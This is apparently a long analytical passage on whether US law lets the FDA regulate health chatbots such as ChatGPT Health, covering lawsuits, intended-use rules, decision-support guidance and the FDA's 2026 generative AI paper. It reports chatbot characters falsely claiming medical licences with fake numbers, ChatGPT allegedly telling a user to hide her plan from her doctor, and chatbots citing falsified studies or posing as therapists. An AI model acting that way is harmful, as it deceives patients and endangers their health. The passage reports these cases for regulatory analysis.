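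In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. A state task force had been looking since February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. An important part of the state's case is that a character on the site gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, then looked for the same behaviour elsewhere. It used online articles and message boards to identify ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when asked.

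The check shows that the problem also exists outside Character.AI, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter it, because the reporter went looking for doctors and asked for their licence numbers. The risk also depends on who created the character. Someone who has just typed in a description of a doctor knows that the doctor is invented, but a user who picks a ready-made character and receives a licence number might believe it.

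In the private suits, Winters and Wan's parents need to connect ChatGPT's answers to an injury, which requires medical evidence. Pennsylvania has to prove a false claim to hold a licence, which is visible in the transcript even if the character's advice was correct and nobody was harmed.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible. To learn how common it is, researchers would need to know how many people used chatbots for health and how many were harmed. OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people a week is a rough guide to how many use ChatGPT for health, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many people chatbots have harmed.

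If one in a million of those people came to serious harm each week, there would be about 300 cases a week, or more than 15,000 a year. At one in 100 million, there would be about 150 a year. A handful of case reports and lawsuits is consistent with either rate, because most injuries probably never lead to a published report or a lawsuit.

Cases are easy to miss even when a doctor is involved. The man with bromism at first said he took no medications or supplements, and he described his experiment only after treatment had begun to work. Wan allegedly hid her plan from her doctor on ChatGPT's advice. Without the chat logs, her death might have looked like any other case of SUDEP.

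Publicity can also push the count up. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, and coverage of one suit may encourage other people to contact the same lawyers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, accepts submissions and can hold several reports of one event. A rise in reported cases could therefore reflect more attention, more use or more danger.

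Device manufacturers must report injuries to the FDA, and these reports provide a more systematic count. If ChatGPT were a regulated device, OpenAI would very likely have had to report Wan's death once it learned of the allegations, even if it disputed the lawsuit. Because the FDA has not treated ChatGPT as a device, OpenAI can investigate a complaint without making anything public.

Device reports alone would not give a rate of injury either. The FDA warns against using them that way, because many injuries go unreported and the agency often doesn't know how many people use a product. But the reports would put cases from different companies in one place and a common format. If several people had seizures after a chatbot helped them stop lamotrigine, FDA staff could notice the pattern before any case reached court.

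To measure the rate of harm reliably, researchers would need to follow a defined group of people after they asked a chatbot about their health, record what they did and compare their outcomes with those of similar people who had not used one. This would also capture benefits, such as strokes treated sooner. OpenAI could help by recruiting users who agreed to share their conversations and medical records, since chat logs alone seldom show what happened to a patient afterwards.

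## Whether US law already makes these chatbots medical devices

Existing US law probably allows the FDA to treat some health features of chatbots as medical devices, regardless of the terms of use. The case is strongest for Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI designed and promoted for health, and weakest for a general-purpose chatbot whose developer doesn't mention health. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have settled the question, and Law360 reports that courts have done little to work out whether a chatbot is a medical device or a wellness product.

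### How the law establishes intent

The main rule on intended use is 21 CFR 801.4, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021). Under its test, described earlier, a company's statements, its product's design and the circumstances of distribution can all show "objective intent". The private intentions of the company's executives do not decide the matter. In a 2013 trial over synthetic drugs, the judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

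The rule's text defines the phrase only for certain other regulations, most of them about labelling. But when the FDA explained its latest amendments to the rule in the Federal Register (2021), it said the same kinds of evidence help decide whether a product is a device at all.

One commenter on those amendments argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", a point it took from the four dissenting justices in a 2000 Supreme Court tobacco case. The majority left the question open. The FDA also cited the House report on the 1976 device law, which says that the government may consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device. The agency was defending its own position, but lower courts have looked beyond promotional claims since at least the 1950s.

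The 2021 amendments added "design or composition" to the evidence listed in the FDA's rule on intended use. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, described this as an expansion, while the FDA said it was only writing down its existing practice. Either way, a developer can no longer argue that the rule leaves out design.

### What a disclaimer can do

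Courts have often refused to accept a seller's disclaimer. The Federal Register notice describes several examples:

- **Incense.** In 1985 an appeals court held that products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the circumstances showed that the seller meant them as cocaine substitutes.
- **Research chemicals.** A website sold the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs "for research only". A jury convicted the seller on all counts, and an appeals court decided the case in 2016.
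- **Surgeons' gloves.** A manufacturer denied that it intended its gloves for medical procedures. In 1992 a court found that they were devices, partly because the only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use.

OpenAI's statement that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment therefore can't settle the question by itself. But ChatGPT differs from the products in these cases. The incense seller's innocent purpose was a pretence, and the gloves had one customer with one use for them. ChatGPT has real uses outside health care, which accounts for only a small share of its messages. Its disclaimer deserves more weight than "not for human consumption" on a packet of synthetic marijuana, though less than it would if ChatGPT's answers were consistent with it.

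### What a company knows about its users

OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms and publishes figures on how many do. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose may be evidence of intent. The 2021 amendments added an exception, and lawyers have disagreed about how broadly such exceptions apply.

The Code of Federal Regulations protects a company that merely knows people are using its device in a new way, but only if the FDA has already authorised the device or exempted it from 510(k) notification, and only if those people are health care providers. This exception exists because doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for unapproved purposes. It doesn't cover a chatbot that answers the public and that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted. The law firm Mintz (2023) therefore read the exception too broadly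 when it concluded that the FDA could not regulate a chatbot as a device merely because its maker knew that people used it for medical advice, and that the maker would also have to promote or encourage that use.

Under the rule, a company's knowledge of how people use its product "may" show intent, but knowledge alone is not necessarily enough. If it always were, every search engine would be a medical device, since the companies that run them know that people look up symptoms. The more sensible reading is that OpenAI's knowledge is evidence of intent, and its weight depends on everything else the company has done. OpenAI might have trouble even under Mintz's narrower test, because it publicised Ayrin Santoso's story about her mother.

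### The argument about ChatGPT Health

In an article for the Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is already a device. They start from the rule that any relevant evidence can show intent, and say that people will foreseeably use the product to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. Because OpenAI did not build in safeguards against this, they conclude that the use is part of the product's design and that the FDA "should be obligated" to act.

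The first point is sound. They assume the second, but the Gallup survey supports it, since some users said they turned to AI to avoid paying for a visit.

The point about safeguards is weaker, because a medical textbook has no safeguards against self-diagnosis either, and nobody infers from this that its publisher intended it as a device. Reliable safeguards are also hard to build, as Weissman's experiment showed. An FDA example in the Federal Register gives Martin and Peile some support, though. When the agency reviews software, it may ignore a device function that the maker has included but locked, and the maker must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. OpenAI has not locked diagnosis out of ChatGPT.

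The features OpenAI did build are better evidence. Some of them, such as the connection to medical records and the unprompted health updates, have little use outside health. A product's name can also be evidence, and the FDA gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm". "ChatGPT Health" is vaguer, since health includes fitness and diet.

Even if Martin and Peile are right that the product is a device, the FDA would not have to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

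Classifying ChatGPT's health features as a medical device would not make all of ChatGPT one, because the FDA regulates each software function separately. But ChatGPT can now use connected health records in any conversation, so it is no longer obvious where the health function ends.

### Search engines, textbooks and general tools

The main argument that these chatbots are not already medical devices is that a general tool does not become one just because some people use it for medical purposes. Device law gives the FDA authority over devices, not over generative AI as a technology, and the agency accepts that developers of foundation models generally don't intend them as devices.

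That observation fits a company that sells access to a model for others to build on. It fits ChatGPT less well, because OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's features and writes its advertising. Of the other general tools, a search engine resembles a chatbot more than a textbook does. Both accept a list of symptoms, but a search engine traditionally returned pages that other people had written and left the user to draw a conclusion, whereas a chatbot draws one itself.

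In response, developers can make a good case that a chatbot's ability to diagnose may be a by-product of its general design, since it draws conclusions about leases and recipes in exactly the same way. Under US law, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on what the company intends it for, and a by-product of general design is poor evidence that the company intends it for diagnosis.

The case that a chatbot is not a medical device is weaker when its developer trains it specifically for medicine. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that general-purpose systems challenge established principles of risk management, and note that a provider can optimise one for a medical task such as answering questions about lung cancer. OpenAI uses doctors' feedback to improve ChatGPT's health answers. But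 it would be perverse if making a chatbot safer turned it into a medical device. When a drug company sends health care providers extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat the warnings as evidence that the company intends that use. By analogy, training a chatbot to send people with chest pain to hospital should not count against its developer, but training it to name the right antibiotic is harder to excuse as a warning.

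An opinion piece in Reason (2025) objects to device status for mental health chatbots on the grounds that the cost of regulation would keep useful help from people who need it. That objection concerns what the FDA should do and doesn't affect which products the definition covers. The article also separates general-purpose chatbots from products such as Ash and Wysa, which their makers designed for sensitive conversations. That specialised design makes Ash and Wysa easier to classify as devices under the intended-use test.

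### Free speech

Developers could also make two First Amendment arguments. The narrower one concerns the FDA's use of their statements as evidence of intent. *In re FDA Amendments to Intended Uses Regulations*, by the advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, objects that the 2021 rule lets the FDA treat almost any statement by a manufacturer as implicit promotion. The FDA answers that it uses a company's words only to show intent, which the Supreme Court allowed in a 1993 criminal case, *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*. Federal appeals courts have accepted this reasoning in FDA cases, including one about e-cigarettes in 2019, so the FDA can probably use OpenAI's announcements as evidence.

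The FDA's answer does not address the broader argument that a chatbot's output is itself speech. If the agency required authorisation before a chatbot could recommend nitrofurantoin, it would be restricting the recommendation, not just citing it as evidence. Barbara Evans, a law professor, made a related objection in a petition against the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support. According to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, she argued that limiting the information a doctor receives also limits what the doctor can tell a patient. The FDA had not responded to the petition when Medmarc wrote.

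The FDA could point out that an insulin calculator also produces only information, and the agency has long treated such calculators as devices. It is hard to predict whether a court would side with the FDA or with developers. A win for developers would limit what the FDA can require of a chatbot, even one that meets the definition of a device.

### The general wellness policy

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, low-risk products for uses such as fitness, sleep and stress management. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the new conditions for products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate measurements such as blood pressure. The company must intend the results solely for wellness. The product must not be for diagnosing or treating disease, and its output must not "prompt or guide specific clinical action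 or medical management".

A chatbot that summarised a month of sleep data from a user's watch might fit this policy, but not if it told her that her heart rate was abnormal. The policy allows a notice that seeing a professional may be helpful, as long as the notice doesn't describe the reading as abnormal. A chatbot with a single text box could easily go from summarising data to calling a reading abnormal when the user asks a follow-up question. The bladder-infection answer, which included a diagnosis and a dose, falls well outside the policy.

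The revision also suggests how the FDA might approach chatbots. In an earlier letter, the agency had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, that its blood pressure feature was a device even if WHOOP presented it as a wellness feature, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. Gonzalez and Newberger think the new policy removes most of the force of that letter. At least for wearables, the FDA now gives more weight to the purpose a company states and less to what the product measures. The agency is therefore less likely to adopt Martin and Peile's argument soon, although the law would still allow it to.

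### The 2022 and 2026 guidance compared

If a chatbot function has a medical purpose, its developer might still rely on the exemption for clinicians' software. The exemption's four statutory criteria have not changed since 2016, but the FDA has changed how it applies them. The table compares the FDA's (2022) guidance with the version that the FDA (2026) issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January.

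| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 as a specific output | May qualify for the same enforcement discretion |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
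| Explaining how the software works | Describe its logic or methods, data and validation | Describe its general approach, data and validation, in detail that suits the user |
| Software for patients or caregivers | Meets the definition of a device | Meets the definition of a device |

Among law firms, Gonzalez and Newberger see these changes as a more expansive reading of the exemption, while Covington sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation. The text supports Covington, at least for chatbots, because software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion and remains a device in law. The FDA has only said that it does not intend to enforce the rules, and it could change its mind. Contrary to what both firms say, both versions of the guidance mention AI, but only by giving "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a method that a maker might describe.

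The guidance does not explain how to decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. That sounds much like a doctors' version of the bladder-infection app. But doctors usually have more than one suitable antibiotic for an uncomplicated bladder infection, so an app that named only nitrofurantoin might not meet the condition as written.

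Earlier drafts of the FDA's guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some decision support software for patients and caregivers. The FDA dropped this proposal from the final 2022 guidance (Arnold & Porter, 2022) and did not restore it in the 2026 revision. Its separate policy for low-risk patient apps still applies.

### A worked example: epinephrine for anaphylaxis

GPT-4 recommended epinephrine for anaphylaxis in Weissman's experiment. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for advice in medical emergencies. A user types that someone has hives, a swollen tongue and trouble breathing minutes after eating peanuts, and the chatbot replies, "Give epinephrine now." The company's purpose is clearly medical, so the chatbot is a device unless it meets all four criteria.

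| Criterion | For a doctor, 2022 | For a doctor, 2026 | For a bystander, 2022 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No medical images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Failed: specific directive, urgent decision | Failed: specific directive | Failed: user is not a professional |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Failed: urgent decision | Failed: urgent decision | Failed: urgent decision, no professional |
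| Result | Device | Device, without enforcement discretion | Device |

The new enforcement discretion in the 2026 guidance does not cover the doctor's version, even though epinephrine is the only appropriate first treatment. The software must also meet the other criteria, and it fails because a doctor treating anaphylaxis has no time to check the chatbot's reasoning. The FDA reaches the same result in a similar example, software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote for high-risk patients.

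At a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said that use in acute care does not automatically make software a device, and that even a warning about harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion. Anaphylaxis can kill in minutes, so this flexibility would not help here.

The 2026 change matters when the decision is less urgent. Suppose the patient has recovered, and at a routine appointment a doctor asks the software what to prescribe in case of another severe allergic reaction. The software recommends an epinephrine auto-injector. Under the 2022 guidance, it fails the third criterion because it names only one treatment. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA would probably not enforce device requirements if the doctor can review the basis for the advice. If the company offered the same software to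 patients, it would be a device under both versions.

In the emergency, the advice is correct for both users, but neither version of the guidance takes that into account. The 2022 guidance even gave makers a reason to list several options for doctors when only one was right. In anaphylaxis, listing antihistamines beside epinephrine could delay the epinephrine the patient needs.

The example depends on the company's stated purpose. Software that fails the four criteria is not automatically a device, so for a general-purpose chatbot, someone would first have to show that the developer intended it for treatment. The columns for doctors apply only to a product made for professionals, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians. They do not apply when an off-duty nurse asks the ordinary ChatGPT, because her licence does not change whom OpenAI made it for.

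### Whether a clinician can review an LLM's reasons

An LLM can give reasons and citations for its advice, but it is unsettled whether these satisfy the fourth criterion. At the March briefing, FDA staff said that software built on an LLM "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but they did not say what would be sufficient.

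Much depends on whether "basis" means the clinical grounds for the advice or the way the software produced it. A doctor who reads that a guideline recommends epinephrine can check those grounds in the guideline without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. But an LLM's explanation may not show her how the software produced the advice. The LLM writes both by predicting text, so the explanation may be a plausible justification and not a record of what determined the answer.

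Parts of the FDA guidance support each reading. It calls for sources that the user can consult, but also states that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. The difference matters in one of its examples, where software ranks treatments for depression but fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. An LLM that searches a library of studies and links to them could fix that.

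In the other example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors aren't given enough information about its inputs, its training and validation data, or the variables that most influenced the recommendation. Links to guidelines would not fix this, and the developer of a general-purpose LLM would struggle to supply those details.

The clinical reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, which is to keep doctors from relying primarily on software. That reading works only if the citations are real, support the advice and don't leave out contrary evidence. Martin and Peile mention cases in which chatbots confidently cited falsified medical studies. FDA staff said that software fails the second criterion if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM that answers from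 its training alone may have that problem even when the diagnosis is correct.

Usability testing could help show that software meets the fourth criterion. The guidance says developers may need it, though FDA staff had no specific tests to recommend. A useful test would give doctors correct and incorrect advice, with reasons and citations for each, and count how often they rejected the incorrect advice. In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' scores, so developers should not assume that doctors will check the reasons just because the software displays them.

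## What the FDA has cleared and what it is considering

In September 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. A month earlier, the FDA had published a discussion paper on how it might test and monitor generative devices. The paper sets no rules and doesn't settle whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a device.

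### The authorised devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995. Most of the devices are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That route suits programs with a narrow task.

The FDA has granted several generative tools breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with reviewers but does not authorise it to sell the tool. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing one that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and Modella AI has one that analyses pathology images together with clinical data.

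Other companies have stayed outside FDA review. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that turns a user's readings into wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such companies, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many firms are sticking to administrative tools until the agency explains what it wants.

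### UpDoc

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can speak or type to it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites the clearance as proof that a narrow LLM function can be cleared through the 510(k) process. The contradiction with HHS is only apparent, given what the conversational part of the app does.

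According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. Suppose a doctor prescribes 20 units a day and a rule that adds 2 units if the patient's average fasting glucose stays above target. The patient gives the app her morning readings. If their average is still above target, fixed logic calculates a new dose of 22 units, and the app tells her the result.

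The documents the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter describe further limits. The app can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the doctor decides otherwise, so this patient's next dose would stay between 16 and 24 units. If she reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

HHS and Innolitics could both be right, for either of two reasons. HHS may count a device as generative only if a generative model produces the medical output, which in UpDoc's case is the dose. Or UpDoc may not be on the FDA's list, since the FDA compiles the list from public information and the words "AI" and "LLM" appear nowhere in the decision summary. Either way, the FDA has not cleared an LLM that decides on treatment.

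The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad. The "Clinical Studies" section of the decision summary contains only the words "Not applicable". UpDoc's maker instead supplied software and cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

This is defensible for the calculation itself, because fixed logic gives the same dose every time and an earlier device worked similarly. But that reasoning doesn't cover the conversation. If a patient says "one eighteen, sorry, one eighty" and the app records 118, it will calculate the wrong dose even if its arithmetic is correct. The company may well have tested for this, but the summary contains no figures on how often the app misunderstands people.

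The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that a company may make later without a new submission. UpDoc's maker can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, for example. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the maker could not use the plan to let an LLM choose the dose.

UpDoc is of little use as a precedent for ChatGPT. A company seeking 510(k) clearance needs an earlier device with the same intended use, and UpDoc is intended to carry out a plan that a clinician has written. In the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote the plan itself.

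### Two advisory meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, on generative AI, in November 2024. According to the FDA's summary, the agency's Aldo Badano listed difficulties including defining what a product is for and overseeing systems that change. MedTech Dive reported that the committee agreed it may be important for patients and clinicians to know when they are using a generative AI device. Patient advocate Grace Cordovano told the committee that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know if AI was used in their care.

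The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, none of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by then was for a mental health condition. Experts wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, and worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

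Neither meeting produced agreement on what the FDA should do. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argues the agency's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants updated routes to market. A later consultation on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments, which were similarly split, according to MedTech Dive. Patients called for stronger reporting after sale, and device companies opposed new requirements.

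### The two axes of risk

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The document starts with a grid for judging how risky a function is.

The horizontal axis shows what the function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for someone's future risk of heart disease belongs in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care belongs in the second. The vertical axis shows the harm, from limited to severe, that could result from relying on a wrong output.

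Both axes of the grid matter. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Giving information can also be high-risk. Innolitics reports that the FDA places advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, but places high on it advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department or how to adjust long-acting insulin.

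The FDA has not placed any of ChatGPT's answers on the grid, but its examples suggest where three of them would go:

| Chatbot's answer | What it does | Harm if it is wrong | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your cholesterol has risen slightly since last year | Informs | Limited: needless worry, or a slow trend missed | Low |
| You probably have a bladder infection; take nitrofurantoin for five days | Directs an action | Moderate: the wrong drug, or a kidney infection left to get worse | Middle |
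| Your sudden headache is probably a migraine; lie down in a dark room | Directs an action | Severe: bleeding around the brain can kill within hours | High |

A disclaimer would not make these answers much less directive. The FDA is considering whether to judge directiveness by substance, so an instruction that ends with "talk to your doctor" would still count as an instruction. It may also rate a function as riskier when patients use it, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot an error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a conversation may become more directive as it goes on. The FDA would therefore assess whole conversations, and Wan's would have to be read the same way.

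The grid works less well for a general-purpose chatbot than for a single-purpose product, because the same chatbot could give all three answers in the table in quick succession. Its maker would have to either meet the standard for the riskiest answer the chatbot might give or reliably stop it from giving that answer. Weissman's experiment suggests that a prompt alone won't reliably stop it.

The grid also does not include accuracy. A chatbot that is nearly always right about headaches would fall in the same square as one that is often wrong, and only testing would show the difference.

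### Testing software like a clinician

The FDA accepts that the range of inputs and outputs for a generative device "may be too large" for conventional testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Nobody can test doctors on every patient they will see either, so medicine relies on exams and supervised practice. The FDA is considering something similar for software.

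The exam would be a set of benchmarks, standard tests that the maker can run quickly and repeat. The FDA lists ten things they might cover, several of which match failures in the studies described earlier. One is recognising danger and advising the right urgency, where ChatGPT Health failed on the asthma case. Another is asking follow-up questions, which matters because so many people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. A third is answering consistently when a question is repeated or reworded, which was also a problem in that trial.

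The list also includes staying within scope, even when users try to manipulate the device or a long conversation drifts. The device would also fail if it refused too often, and advising everyone to go to the emergency department would count as an error. These additions are sensible because a developer could otherwise make a chatbot appear safe by preventing it from giving useful advice.

The FDA would want the maker to test the finished product as patients will use it, not the foundation model alone. Any person or LLM judging the answers should be independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the model's developer. HealthBench would not meet that standard for an OpenAI product, because an OpenAI model grades the answers.

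Public benchmarks also have weaknesses. A model's training data may have included the questions, and once most models score near the top, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, one idea in the paper is for qualified third parties to keep test sets that developers can't see.

After the benchmarks would come clinical confirmation, the counterpart of supervised practice. The FDA describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

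1. The maker runs the device on records of past patients and compares its output with a reference or with experts' judgement.
2. The device runs silently during real care, and nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. Actors or volunteers play patients with set problems.
4. Independent clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

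Not every device would need the fifth method. Giese (2026) points out in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that the first two methods don't work for a chatbot that holds a conversation. A patient's reply depends on what the chatbot has just asked, so an old conversation can't show how a patient would have responded to a new model. Giese is a partner at Innolitics and sells this kind of work, but the point is correct. The same problem affects most written-case tests and leaves developers of conversational products with the more expensive methods.

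The choice of comparison could matter as much as the method. The FDA asks whether to compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care, if any, that patients would get without the device. The last comparison is the fairest for people who turn to AI because they don't want to pay to see a doctor. A chatbot might still show no benefit, since people in the Oxford trial were no better at choosing care with an LLM than without one.

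Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds the analogy with doctors less convincing. She thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and she doubts that new names will help. In her view, the FDA should first have addressed how a maker should specify what a generative device is supposed to do, because without a specification the maker has nothing to test against. This criticism applies most strongly to chatbots offered for use on any subject.

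### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards, which is the most consequential idea in the paper. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for signs that performance is getting worse.

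Innolitics is enthusiastic about monitoring devices after launch. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and that large early studies can bankrupt a small company. All of this is true, but monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it.

Reviewing random samples of conversations can miss rare failures for a long time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 health conversations. If clinicians review 1,000 random conversations, there is about a 90% chance that they will see no dangerous advice. They would need to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so the same failure rate would mean at least 30,000 dangerous conversations a week. Reviewers could improve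 their odds of finding these failures by concentrating on conversations about emergencies and drug doses.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. Existing guidance allows the agency to settle some questions with data collected after a product goes on sale rather than before, but in her experience it has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some kinds of monitoring.

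### Master files for foundation models

For devices that run on another company's LLM, the FDA suggests that the LLM's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential master file to the agency. Device makers could then, with the developer's permission, refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents.

Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this arrangement resembles one used for gel capsules, whose maker can tell the FDA how it produces them without telling the drug company that uses them. A file on an LLM might cover its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and a commitment to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

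This would help the maker of the bladder-infection app, but not someone who asks ChatGPT the same question directly. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would change that. Developers might disclose more if enough of their customers wanted to sell authorised devices and chose models on the basis of disclosure.

### Whether any of this reaches ChatGPT

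The FDA says the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. HHS told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance came years later.

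The FDA would apply the paper's ideas only to medical devices, even if it adopted all of them. Covington criticises the paper for not addressing whether a function is a device at all, which it says is the question that matters most to many developers. A general-purpose chatbot would come under the new approach only if the FDA decided that one of its functions had a medical intended use.

The FDA does not currently regulate commercial chatbots in practice, but it could probably already treat some features of Health in ChatGPT as devices. MedTech Dive's statement that commercial chatbots "don't currently fall under the FDA's purview" is therefore accurate about what the agency does but goes too far as a statement of law. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have classified their generative tools as outside the agency's jurisdiction to look again, particularly if the tools give patients health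 information presented as educational.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, among others.

Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting device innovation. These positions concern products that the law already treats as devices,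 so they don't settle how consumer chatbots should be treated.

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers as well as device makers and health systems, supports judging risk on two axes. But in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA not to apply the framework to software functions that don't meet the legal definition of a device. If developers are right that they don't intend their chatbots for diagnosis, the Chamber's approach would exclude those chatbots from the framework.

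Patient advocates want nearly the opposite. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive before the comment period closed that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

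Abinader's proposal is a better match than the Chamber's for how people use chatbots, but it is harder to carry out under current law because the FDA has to find that a chatbot has a medical purpose before regulating it as a device. Congress would probably have to change the definition of a device to cover every chatbot that answers health questions.

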